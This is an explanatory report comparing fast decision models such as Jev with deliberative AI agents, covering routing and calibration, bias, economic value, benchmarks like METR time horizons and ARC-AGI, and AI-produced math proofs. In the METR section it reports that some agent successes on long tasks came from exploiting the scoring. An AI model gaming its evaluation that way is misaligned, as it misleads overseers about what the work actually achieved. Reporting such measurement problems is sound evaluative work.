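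Jev had particular trouble catching errors in its input. When Yang and colleagues added a summary that left out the latest change, Jev usually repeated the outdated answer, even though the log contradicted it. Its confidence was also almost useless for detecting these mistakes. A randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 83% of the time when the wrong answers came from Jev misreading the logs, but only 53% of the time when they came from the outdated summary, which is barely better than chance.

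### When to ask a slower model

A company can send each question to a decision model first and pass the uncertain ones to a slower model or a person. TypeSafe AI's *Introduction* lists this among its recommended patterns as "confidence-gated routing".

Passing on a question is worthwhile when the expected saving from fewer errors is greater than the extra cost:

(e_fast − e_slow) × L > c

Here e_fast and e_slow are the two models' chances of being wrong, L is the cost of a mistake, and c is the cost of asking the slower model, including any cost of delay. In System1-Arena, Jev was wrong 27.4% of the time and Opus 18.9%, and a request to Opus cost about 1.04 cents. If each request contains one question and delay costs nothing, sending every question on to Opus pays for itself when a mistake costs more than 1.04 / 0.085, or about 12 cents.

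Jev's probabilities make it possible to decide question by question. If Jev gives its answer a probability p and is well calibrated, its chance of being wrong is 1 − p. Opus made 31% fewer errors overall. If that held at every level of confidence, the company should ask Opus when:

0.31 × (1 − p) × L > c

| Cost of a mistake | Ask Opus when Jev's probability for its answer is below |
|---|---|
| 5 cents | 33% |
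| 10 cents | 67% |
| $1 | 97% |
| $10 | 99.7% |

The more likely answer to a yes-or-no question always has a probability of at least 50%, so if a mistake costs 5 cents, the company would never pass one of these questions to Opus. If a mistake costs $10, it would pass nearly all of them. But Opus is unlikely to improve on Jev equally at every level of confidence.

*JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) examined this pattern in models judging other models' answers. GPT-6 did better than Jev only where Jev was unsure. Passing an answer to the slower model when Jev gives it a 99% probability may therefore gain nothing, even if a mistake is expensive. A company should measure the slower model's advantage separately at each level of confidence.

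With a cut-off of 90%, the company would accept 3,744 of Jev's verdicts in that test and send on the other 1,106, or 23%. At System1-Arena's prices, using Jev for every request and Opus for 23% of them would cost about $2.42 per 1,000 requests, compared with $10.38 for Opus alone.

The rule can go wrong if the probabilities are inaccurate. In *Jev thinks "I don't know", but doesn't say it*, Porcedda (2026) tested Jev on problems with exactly known probabilities, such as the chance of an event given a table of counts. Jev's probabilities were off by an average of 8 percentage points when the question was a Noul, but by 24 points when it was a Choice between "true" and "false".

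In one of Porcedda's examples, a wrong decision carries a penalty of 100, and passing the question to a slower process or a person carries a penalty of 45. Jev's Choice output gives "true" a probability of 63.2%, so acting on "true" has an expected penalty of 36.8 and looks like the best option. After a correction that Porcedda fitted to the test problems, the probability is 40%. Acting on "false" would then be the best option, with an expected penalty of 40, compared with 60 for "true".

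Deußer and colleagues, by contrast, found Jev's Choice probabilities well calibrated. But they checked how often Jev's top answer was right on ordinary datasets, while Porcedda checked whether Jev could report a probability that followed from the input. Deußer and colleagues' result is somewhat reassuring for a company that wants to catch wrong classifications, but a company that wants an estimate of risk has reason to worry about Porcedda's.

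A cut-off that works in one setting may also fail in another. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) set a cut-off on English text so that the answers Jev accepted would be at least 95% accurate. The same cut-off met that target in only 8 of 51 other locales (combinations of language and region). Cut-offs don't transfer well between products either. *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026) found that OpenAI's Decisions API was underconfident when choosing agents' actions, so a high cut-off would send on many correct answers.

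For routing, a model mainly has to give its wrong answers lower confidence than its right ones, so good calibration alone does not make routing work better. A developer can use labelled examples to correct a consistent bias in the probabilities. On medical exam questions, *Jev in Medicine* measured a calibration error of 6.3 points for Jev and 14.6 for GPT-6 Sol. Jev gave its answer a probability of at least 90% on about half the questions, and was right on 93.4% of those, but GPT-6 Sol matched that accuracy when it answered about the same share of the questions.

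### Opacity and bias

Jev gives no reasons for its answers. In *Jev introduces a new shape of LLM* (2026), the software developer Simon Willison objects that if Jev marks a message as spam, nobody can see what in the message led to that result. Ordinary language models are opaque too, but they can write out reasons, though these may be inaccurate.

Willison worries most about hidden bias and hopes that nobody will use Jev to rank job applicants. In a quick trial, Willison had Jev rate every city in the San Francisco Bay Area using the question "Good city?" Cupertino, which is wealthy, ranked first, and East Palo Alto, which has long been poorer than its neighbours, ranked last. The trial cannot show which associations produced the ranking, and the question was vague. But an employer who asked whether someone was a "good candidate" would be relying on a similarly vague judgment.

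Almeida's launch post partly addresses concerns about control. Jev can return only the permitted answers, so the surrounding code limits what it can do. This restriction prevents some unexpected behaviour, but it would not provide a rejected applicant with an explanation for a low score.

Willison suggests a more practical remedy: running many structured experiments. For example, an employer could change only the name on an application and check whether the score changes. Such tests are very cheap with Jev; Deußer and colleagues sent it 346,009 requests for less than $10.

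Tests of a decision model have to cover individual answers as well as averages. *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026) found that changing the order of the options left Jev's overall accuracy stable but changed which questions it got wrong. An employer who checked only the average could miss that some applicants' results depended on the order of the options.

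## The economic value of each approach so far

"Economic value" can mean at least four things. Suppose an insurer pays an AI company $10,000 a month for software that sorts claims. That payment is the AI company's revenue. If the software replaces $30,000 of staff time a month, the insurer saves $20,000. If the staff stay and handle extra claims, the insurer gains output instead. Customers benefit if they get their money sooner, though this may not show up in anyone's accounts.

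The measures can move in opposite directions. If competition pushes the software's price down to $2,000, the AI company's revenue falls by $8,000 and the insurer's saving rises by the same amount, even though the software does the same work.

Company filings give good evidence about revenue. Evidence on cost savings comes mostly from companies' own claims, and most evidence on output comes from programming. Researchers know least about benefits to users, partly because users often pay nothing for them. For example, a good hurricane forecast can help a town evacuate in time even if no one earns money from it.

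### Ads, recommendations and fraud checks

Advertising is probably the largest business that depends on fast learned predictions. When someone opens Instagram, the platform has to choose between many ads in a fraction of a second. For each one, a network estimates the chance that this person will click or buy, and the platform ranks the ads by roughly:

value of showing the ad = advertiser's bid × probability of the action

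If one advertiser offers $10 per purchase and the network estimates a 0.2% chance that this user will buy, showing the ad is worth 2 cents. If another advertiser offers $4 but has a 0.7% chance of a sale, its ad is worth 2.8 cents and wins the slot. When the network gets these probabilities wrong, the platform shows people ads they ignore and loses money on each one.

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, reported revenue of about $201 billion for 2025, nearly all of it from advertising. Meta would earn most of that without its latest neural networks, because advertisers are paying to reach billions of people and older models could also rank ads, though less well.

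Comparing a new model with the one it replaced gives a better idea of what the new model is worth. *Meta's Generative Ads Model (GEM)* (2025) reports that a large new model raised conversions, such as purchases, by 5% on Instagram and 3% on Facebook's main feed. Meta uses GEM to train the smaller networks that rank ads in live use, a form of distillation. If ad revenue rose in proportion, a 3–5% gain would be worth about $6–10 billion a year. But advertisers may not raise their spending in line with results, and the conversion figures are Meta's own.

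In *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025), Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues used variation in what Netflix's system showed people to estimate how much they would watch under simpler methods. Replacing the system with matrix factorization, a standard technique from the 2000s, would cut viewing by about 4%, while recommending whatever is popular would cut it by about 12%. The older learned model would therefore provide most of the current system's gain over a popularity list.

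In an earlier Netflix paper, published in 2015, Carlos Gomez-Uribe and Neil Hunt estimated that personalization and recommendations were worth more than $1 billion a year, mainly because fewer subscribers cancelled. The estimate is for the whole system, not the latest improvement to it.

Users who watch or listen more are not necessarily better off. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (2020), by David Holtz and colleagues, reports a randomized experiment on Spotify in which some users got personalized podcast recommendations and others got popular podcasts. Personalization raised podcast streams per user by about 29% but made each person's listening about 12% less varied.

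For *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid people to stop using Facebook for four weeks. The typical participant wanted about $100 to stop, which suggests that people valued the service, yet those who stopped reported slightly higher well-being. The experiment covered Facebook as a whole, so it can't show how much its ranking of posts contributed to these results.

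Fraud detection has a more obvious benefit, since almost everyone wants it to work. The payments company Stripe reported in 2025 that a new model had raised the share of card-testing attacks caught at large businesses from 59% to 97%. In these attacks, criminals make small purchases to find out which stolen card numbers still work. The increase is impressive, but the catch rate doesn't measure how many honest customers the model turned away, and Stripe was describing its own product.

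### What AI companies earn

Filings from AI companies give the best evidence of what customers will pay for deliberation, although they do not report it separately from fast answers. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus a US company files before selling shares to the public, appeared on October 26, 2026. The company added results through the end of September a week later, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026).

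| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Computing and infrastructure | Operating profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | $3.4 billion | −$1.7 billion |
| Second | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | +$1.0 billion |
| Third | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | −$0.6 billion |

The third-quarter and nine-month figures come from the filing, as reported by Nolan and in *Anthropic*, a profile by the investment-research firm Sacra. The first-quarter costs and loss were calculated by subtraction.

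Revenue in the third quarter was about 12 times its level a year earlier. The operating loss came partly from expensive short-term computing contracts and a non-cash charge of $2 billion for matching employees' donations. Anthropic's net loss was far larger, at $80.7 billion in the first half of the year (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). About $72 billion of that reflects changes in the value of convertible notes and similar instruments, so the net loss is a poor measure of whether selling AI is profitable.

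It is still unclear whether the business will be profitable in the long run. Anthropic has committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on computing, with about half due before 2031.

OpenAI's annual revenue run rate was over $40 billion by August 2026, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic's was $47 billion in May, and Sacra estimates that it reached $80 billion in October. A run rate usually multiplies a recent month's revenue by 12, so it is higher than actual annual revenue when a company is growing quickly. Fortune warns that the two companies may not calculate their figures in the same way.

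Customers who pay by use, mostly by the token, supplied 79% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and subscribers supplied the rest. This makes revenue a poor measure of how useful deliberation is, because a model that writes ten times as many tokens to reach the same answer brings in roughly ten times as much revenue from it. Anthropic also estimates that price cuts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, although customers who got the same work for less were better off.

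Adding companies' revenues together can also count the same value twice. If a software company pays Anthropic $10 for tokens and charges its own customers $15 for the product, the two companies report a combined $25 of revenue for something customers bought for $15. About a quarter of Anthropic's revenue came from five customers.

### Output from coding agents

Coding agents are the clearest commercial success for deliberative systems. They read a codebase, edit files, run tests and try again when something fails. Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, became generally available in May 2025. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code was bringing in more than $2.5 billion a year, over twice as much as at the start of 2026.

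Several researchers have measured what programmers produce with such tools. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm whose management had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of pull requests (proposed code changes) per developer doubled. The firm later undid no larger a share of them than before, so the extra changes were apparently no more faulty. But developers who know that managers are counting pull requests can split one change into two, and some of the changes the firm kept may have been unnecessary.

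The economists Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liu Yang studied whether more coding led to more software releases and downloads. MIT Sloan reported in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match. At the 180% figure, developers were doing more than twice as much coding for each release.

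Some of that extra work may have gone into larger or better releases, which would not show up in a count of releases. Much of it probably stalled at steps that AI had sped up less, such as reviewing code, deciding what to build and finding people who want it. A real 180% increase in one part of a job can therefore add far less to the finished product.

### Tests made from paid work

Besides measuring revenue from customers, researchers can test what the systems are able to do for them. GDPval, a test OpenAI introduced in 2025, consists of tasks written by experienced professionals in 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses and mechanical engineers. A model receives instructions and any reference files, then produces work such as a legal brief, a care plan or a spreadsheet. Experts in the same occupation compare its work with a professional's without knowing which is which.

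In the first results, the best model was Claude Opus 4.1, whose work was at least as good as the expert's in 47.6% of comparisons, according to TechRadar's *Claude just beat GPT-5, Gemini, and Grok in real-world job tasks*. In later results, the top model reached about 74%.

The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs its own version, GDPval-AA, which gives models a chess-style rating. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 1866, and Muse Wonder Full and Kimi K3.1 Pro are within 10 points of it. With a 10-point gap, judges should prefer the leader's work only about 51% of the time, so price may matter more than quality to a buyer choosing among the top models.

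In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 points below GPT-5.6 Sol, the model it replaced, on an earlier version of this test. Astra also took fewer turns (rounds of acting and looking at the result), with 24 per task compared with 45 for Sol and 60 for Claude Opus 5. Astra may have stopped too early, but other differences between the models could also explain its lower score.

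The Remote Labor Index is much harder. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, the benchmark has 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, such as architecture, game development and video animation. Professionals spent more than 6,000 hours on them, an average of over 25 hours each. The Decoder puts their combined value at $144,000, or an average of $600 each. Human evaluators compare the agent's work on each project with a paid professional's, and the automation rate is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good.

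When the test came out, the best agent completed 2.5% of the projects. About eight months later, Claude Fable 5 completed 16.1%, Claude Opus 4.8 completed 8.3% and GPT-5.5 completed 6.3%. Part of the improvement may not come from the models themselves, since the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes pairing them with stronger tools for running agents. If the projects Fable 5 completed were of average value, they were worth about $23,000 of the $144,000 total.

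The gap between a score of 74% on GDPval and 16% on the Remote Labor Index partly reflects differences in the tasks. GDPval tasks usually take hours, come with the necessary background and mostly produce a document. Many Remote Labor Index projects take days and produce a 3D model or an animation, where an agent has to notice when something looks wrong.

In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect progress on both tests to go along with real usefulness, but they consider the tasks too self-contained for high scores to imply that AI could replace a profession.

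### How METR measures task length

METR's measure works differently, because its unit is time. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, skilled people first attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and the average time of those who succeed becomes the length of the task. Agents then try each task six times. METR fits a curve relating an agent's chance of success to the task's length, which has roughly this form:

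P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the agent's 50% horizon, and β sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon measures difficulty, not the time the agent spends working, which is usually much shorter.

An agent's time horizon depends heavily on how reliable it has to be. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports METR's estimates for the best public models in early 2026 as about 12 hours at 50% reliability and 1.5 hours at 80%. If success follows a logistic curve in the natural log of task length, those estimates imply a slope (β) of about 0.67. METR's January suite had 228 tasks, only 31 of them eight hours or longer (METR, 2026).

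| Time the task takes a person | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 95% |
| 1.5 hours | 80% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 40 hours | 31% |

Extending the curve to 99% reliability gives a task length of about 44 seconds. METR warns that its tasks cannot measure such high reliability accurately, so the number is only illustrative. Still, it helps explain how a model can do a day's work on a test and be hard to trust unattended. METR's reviewers also judged that, on tasks longer than eight hours, at least 16% of the runs counted as successes were illegitimate, for instance because the agent had exploited the scoring.

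The newest results are higher. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) extended METR's tests in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can complete is doubling every 3.6 months, a tenfold increase each year.

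The update also included tasks that depend on judgment, and models did worse on them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Neither task has the automatic checks that reinforcement learning relies on.

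The exact horizons are less certain than the rate at which they double. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation tried. But a systematic error in the human times as large as the differences between individual people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) shows that multiplying an AI's time horizon by the same factor is not always equally hard. Tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The overall trend in time horizons is better established than the estimate for any single point.

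Real work is messier than these tests. METR's tasks have clear instructions and mostly automatic scoring. The human completion times it uses come from people new to the project, who are slower than those who know it well. METR says that an eight-hour horizon would not mean AI could automate all jobs.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-style horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google published on their own staff's use of AI. At 80% reliability, the METR-style horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. The exact multiples are doubtful because Naam estimated the METR-style horizons from models' scores on a general capability index, not from METR's own measurements. But an error in that conversion could hardly explain such a large gap by itself.

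### Is intelligence what holds back automation?

TypeSafe AI, the company behind Jev, argues in its *Manifesto* that today's models are already intelligent enough to create enormous economic value, and that "the bottleneck isn't raw intelligence". The company thinks they have automated so little because they are hard to build on. Developers train chat models to be pleasant assistants for a person who reads the reply, so someone has to stay involved. Software needs small decisions that it can request as dependably as it queries a database, and that programmers can test, restrict and combine into larger ones.

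TypeSafe sells such a product, so it is arguing for its own approach. Its main evidence is that most software is still not intelligent and ordinary life has barely changed, but other explanations fit these observations just as well.

The consulting firm McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* gives TypeSafe some support. The share of surveyed companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit was flat at 37%, even as spending on models rose sharply. Better models alone have not been enough for most companies to identify an effect on profit. But the 37% figure measures how many companies report an effect, not its size, so it would miss larger gains among those companies. Competition can also lead companies to pass savings on to customers, in which case AI is useful but profits stay the same.

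METR's reliability figures also fit TypeSafe's argument. A model that succeeds half the time on a 12-hour task is impressive, but a company cannot let it process payroll unsupervised.

Evidence from programming is harder to reconcile with the view that tools are the main obstacle. Programmers can call models from their own code, check the results with tests and undo mistakes, which is close to the setting TypeSafe wants for everyone. A study by He and colleagues found no loss of reliability as output doubled. But in Demirer, Musolff and Yang's study, releases rose far less than coding activity. If that view were right, software companies should have turned more of that activity into finished products.

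Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor place more emphasis on organizations. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, distinguishes inventing AI methods from developing products and from adopting them, and argues that adoption takes decades. They cite electricity, from which factories gained little for nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station, until owners rearranged buildings, jobs and training around production lines. They conclude that companies need time to change. TypeSafe makes a similar comparison with early cars, which copied horse-drawn carriages down to the whip socket, but concludes that AI needs a new form.

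One fast system failed because its tests were unreliable. The health software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool returned a simple score that any programmer could use, and it seemed accurate in Epic's own tests, but in use it missed two thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so its predictions partly relied on diagnoses doctors had already made.

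The essay described AI's effect on software engineering as apparently modest, which now looks dated given Anthropic's revenue growth and the doubled output at He and colleagues' firm. Its argument about adoption has held up better, since McKinsey's 37% figure barely changed during a year of rapid technical progress.

Models are still not intelligent enough for some work. Fable 5 failed about 84% of the Remote Labor Index projects, and an easier interface would not have fixed most of the animations. TypeSafe's case is strongest for narrow decisions that software makes repeatedly, where models are already good enough and the remaining problem is using them reliably. McKinsey published its survey in August 2026, a month before Jev came out, so it is too early to tell whether decision models will change the figure.

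### A fraud check and a coding task

Two invented but realistic cases show how differently the approaches earn their value.

A payments company handles 100 million payments a month. One in a thousand is fraudulent, and each fraud costs the company $100. A new single-pass model catches 65% of fraud, compared with 60% for the old one, and blocks no more honest payments. It therefore stops another 5,000 frauds a month, saving $500,000. Running the model costs $5,000 a month at 5 cents per thousand decisions, the price of a request to Jev.

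If blocking an honest payment costs $5 in lost fees and annoyed customers, one extra mistake per thousand honest payments would cancel the whole saving. A company with only a million payments a month would save about $5,000 a month, which might not pay for the engineer who maintains the model.

A software company wants a feature that would take a developer four hours at $100 an hour. It gives the job to an agent that runs on Claude Opus 5.5, at Sacra's listed prices of $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. The agent reads 5 million tokens, mostly by rereading the same files, and writes 200,000, so the computation costs $24. A developer spends half an hour checking the result, which costs $50. If the agent fails, the developer does the job from scratch.

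With a 68% chance of success, roughly what the METR-style curve above gives for a four-hour task, the expected cost is:

$24 + $50 + 0.32 × $400 = $202

If the developer catches every failure, the company saves an average of $198 per task, and the agent would be worth using at any success rate above 18.5%. If one task in twenty looks finished but has a fault that costs $2,000 to repair later, the average saving drops to $98.

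| | Fraud check | Coding task |
|---|---|---|
| Computation | 0.005 cents per payment | $24 per task |
| Average net saving | 0.5 cents per payment | $198 per task |
| Largest remaining cost | Fraud that the model still misses | Work on failed tasks |
| What could erase the saving | Blocking slightly more honest payments | Faults that the reviewer misses |

About 40,000 fraud checks by the fast system save as much money as one coding task by the deliberative system. The fast system's value comes from volume, so a tiny improvement can be worth millions and the model has to be cheap. For the deliberative system, halving the price of tokens would save only $12 per task, while raising the success rate from 68% to 80% would save $48. This is probably why customers still pay for the more expensive models.

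The examples also show that revenue is a poor measure of economic value. The AI company receives $24 for a task that saves its customer $198. Whether anyone else benefits depends on what the developer does with the time saved and whether users wanted the feature.

### Why there is no clean total

The economic value of fast systems is hard to separate from that of deliberative systems because most products contain both. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in 2025, ChatGPT used a fast router to decide whether a question needed reasoning. A coding product may complete a line in one pass and then spend an hour on a bug. A bank can score every payment with a fast network and send the suspicious ones to an agent or a human investigator.

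Even a recommendation system, which seems to rely only on fast pattern-based learning, depends on much more than its neural network. Narayanan and Kapoor note that the surrounding software on a social media platform can contain about a million lines of code.

Financial accounts don't separate the two approaches. Anthropic reports usage and subscriptions without dividing them into reasoning and direct answers, and the same model can produce both. It also couldn't sensibly split the cost of pretraining between them, because every answer depends on pretraining.

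Better bookkeeping would not show how much of a combined system's value comes from each part, because the parts make each other more valuable. Suppose a bank's fast fraud model would save $10 million a year by itself and a slow investigating agent would save $20 million, but together they save $60 million because the agent investigates the payments the model flags. Removing the model would lose $40 million and removing the agent would lose $50 million, for a total of $90 million, which is more than the whole system saves. The bank can measure what either part adds to the other by switching it off for a random sample of payments, but it cannot split the $60 million between them without choosing an arbitrary rule.

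## How each approach fares on unfamiliar problems

A fraud-detection model processes the same kinds of theft repeatedly, and most bugs that a coding agent fixes resemble thousands in its training data. Stored patterns can explain much of their success on such tasks. A general intelligence would also have to handle problems that fit no stored pattern, so unfamiliar problems are the critical test for both fast and deliberative systems.

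Unfamiliar problems are hard to find for a model trained on much of the internet, and they can be unfamiliar in different ways. An open question in mathematics has no known answer to recall, but textbooks cover many of the methods that might solve it. A game with invented rules may need only simple reasoning once the player has worked out the rules.

### The ARC-AGI puzzles

François Chollet published the first ARC-AGI puzzles in 2019 along with his definition of intelligence as efficient learning. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid and get every square right. The invented puzzle below is much smaller than most real ones. R stands for red, B for blue and dots for empty squares.

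| Row | Example 1 input | Example 1 output | Example 2 input | Example 2 output | Test input | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | · · · | · · · | · R · | · · · | B · · | · · · |
| Middle | B · R | · · · | · · · | · · · | R · B | B · · |
| Bottom | · · · | B · R | B · · | B R · | · · · | R · B |

Example 1 fits several rules. The squares might move down one row, they might drop to the bottom, or the lower two rows might swap places. In example 2 the red square moves down two rows and the blue one stays put, so only dropping to the bottom fits both examples. Neither example has two squares in the same column, so the solver also has to assume that objects stack up instead of passing through each other, an assumption people make without noticing.

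ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, keeps this format but often combines several rules in one puzzle. ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small video games that come without instructions.

### Scores with and without reasoning

For years, larger models hardly improved scores on the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. GPT-3 solved none in 2020, and GPT-4o solved about 5% in 2024. Then a preview of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 reached 88% in December 2024, at an estimated $4,500 per puzzle. A year later, GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% at $11.64 per puzzle.

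The cleanest comparison tests the same model with reasoning on and off. The figures in this table come from the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests.

| Solver | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | Cost per ARC-AGI-2 puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 without reasoning | 40% | 8% | $0.22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with up to 64,000 tokens of reasoning | 80% | 38% | $2.40 |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think (February 2026) | 96% | 85% | $13.62 |
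| Panel of people | 98% | 100% | $17 |

Reasoning doubled the model's score on the older puzzles and raised it almost fivefold on the newer ones, at about 11 times the cost. But even without reasoning, the model scored 40%, far above GPT-4o's 5%, so direct answers had also improved a great deal.

The human panel's 100% score on ARC-AGI-2 means that at least two people solved each puzzle. The average participant solved about 60%. By November 2026, ARC Prize listed GPT-6.2 at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2, so neither test can still distinguish the best models from people.

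### Practice and added software

Some of these gains came from practice on the test. OpenAI had trained the o3 preview on 75% of the public training puzzles. These puzzles are meant for training, but most people who take the test have never seen one. In its review of 2025, ARC Prize noted that Gemini 3 Deep Think used the test's colour code in its reasoning, such as 3 for green, although the prompt had mentioned neither the test nor any colours. The model's training data must have contained a lot about ARC.

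Leaked answers probably don't explain the results of the annual ARC Prize contest, because entries run offline on puzzles that the organizers keep private. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the 2025 winner solved 24% of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at 20 cents per puzzle. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that four teams passed 85% in 2026, and the best reached 91.25%. However, these teams built their systems for ARC, so their scores are weaker evidence of general ability.

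Software around the model can also raise scores. The Decoder describes a system from the company Poetiq that has the model write a program for each puzzle, then runs the program, checks it and fixes errors. With Gemini 3 Pro, the system raised the ARC-AGI-2 score from 31% to 54% and the cost per puzzle from 81 cents to about $31.

The method suits ARC because candidate programs can be tested on the examples. A program that fails on any example is wrong, but one that reproduces them all may still be wrong. If the puzzle above had only its first example, "move down one row" would pass the test and still be the wrong rule.

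Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes a contest entry in which several agents write and test programs separately, and another inspects their solutions and revises the answers. The entry scored 87.22% on the ARC-AGI-2 public leaderboard. Frieder attributes the score to a combination of design, inference and training choices, and found no single component that explained it.

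### Games without instructions

In ARC-AGI-3, a player sees a 64×64 grid in up to 16 colours and a list of permitted actions. Nothing explains what the shapes are, what the actions do or how to win. The score rewards efficient learning as well as success. At launch, ARC Prize scored each completed level roughly as:

(actions a person needed / actions the AI needed)², up to a maximum of 1

A model that takes twice as many actions as the human baseline gets 25% for the level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. A very low score can therefore come from inefficient exploration as well as from failure to complete the level.

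Zeng, Wang and colleagues report in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that the best model scored 0.51% on ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026 and 7.78% in early July. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% later in July. ARC Prize attributed this result to stronger logical reasoning, according to The Decoder.

OpenAI objected to the test conditions because the official software discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every action, as if a person had to start each move with only brief notes about the game so far. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a setup that kept the reasoning and summarized older material when the record grew too long. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that it used one standard setup to keep comparisons between companies fair.

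ARC Prize now publishes results for both conditions.

| Model | Standard setup | Company's own memory features |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

Memory explains most of the remaining gap in the table, but not the rise from 0.51% to 81.2% in about eight months, since both scores come from the standard setup. Better-trained models must account for most of that rise. The scores don't separate the effects of pretraining, reinforcement learning and practice on similar games.

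More reasoning per move helps little once a model can keep its earlier work. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for six levels of reasoning effort. In the standard setup, Astra scored 35.2% with effort set to "none" and 62.7% at the maximum. With its memory features on, it scored 96.7% and 98.6% at the same two settings.

Even with effort set to "none", Astra could learn from the outcome of each action and use what it found in later moves, so a whole game was still a long chain of dependent steps. The result is therefore not evidence for single-pass answers, but it does suggest that much of the apparent need for longer thought was a need for better memory. Keeping the record also reduced the cost of a high-effort run from about $41,000 to $19,000.

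People remain much cheaper. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per attempt plus $5 for each completed game, so $19,000 would have bought more than 1,000 attempts. But Astra needed less experience. At maximum effort, it used fewer actions than the median successful person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average.

When it could run code, Astra also built its own tools. In a maze game with guards and patrols, it wrote one program to find a route, another to handle combat and a third to predict where the patrols would go. Zeng and colleagues' software makes this systematic by directing models to write the game's rules as a program, test its predictions against past moves, then use it to plan. Using Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, the software scored about 99% on the public games. That score is slightly inflated because the researchers reran low-scoring games with the stronger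 model and kept the better result.

Success on static puzzles does not guarantee success in the games. Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, scores 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 but 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. The games are also simpler than ordinary life, because the same action in the same situation always has the same effect and each level has a definite end.

### Open problems in mathematics

Nobody can have memorized the solution to an open problem. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems in mathematics by how often papers mention them, and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the six months to early December 2026. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, when the most in a single year was four. Among the top 300 problems, only a fifth of AI results were counterexamples, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

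On October 5, the computer scientists Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams published a proof refuting two assumptions about how fast programs can solve certain problems. The 3SUM problem asks whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. Researchers had assumed that the time needed to solve it must grow essentially as the square of the list's length. The new method lowers the exponent from 2 to 1.9992. For finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network, the exponent falls from 3 to 2.9995. An internal Anthropic model produced the proof, and the two researchers simplified and strengthened it.

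The practical gain is tiny. Even for a billion numbers, the lower exponent alone saves less than 2% of the steps. But theorists had used these assumptions to argue that many other programs could not be made much faster, and those arguments no longer hold.

The next day OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, along with a version in Lean, a language that lets software check every step. The conjecture concerns puzzles in which each link in a network pairs each label at one end with exactly one label at the other. According to the conjecture, it is NP-hard to distinguish puzzles where almost every link can be satisfied from those where almost none can. NP-hard means at least as hard as thousands of other problems with no known fast solution. The result implies that even slightly beating the standard approximations for many practical optimization problems is also NP-hard. Dana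 Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction.

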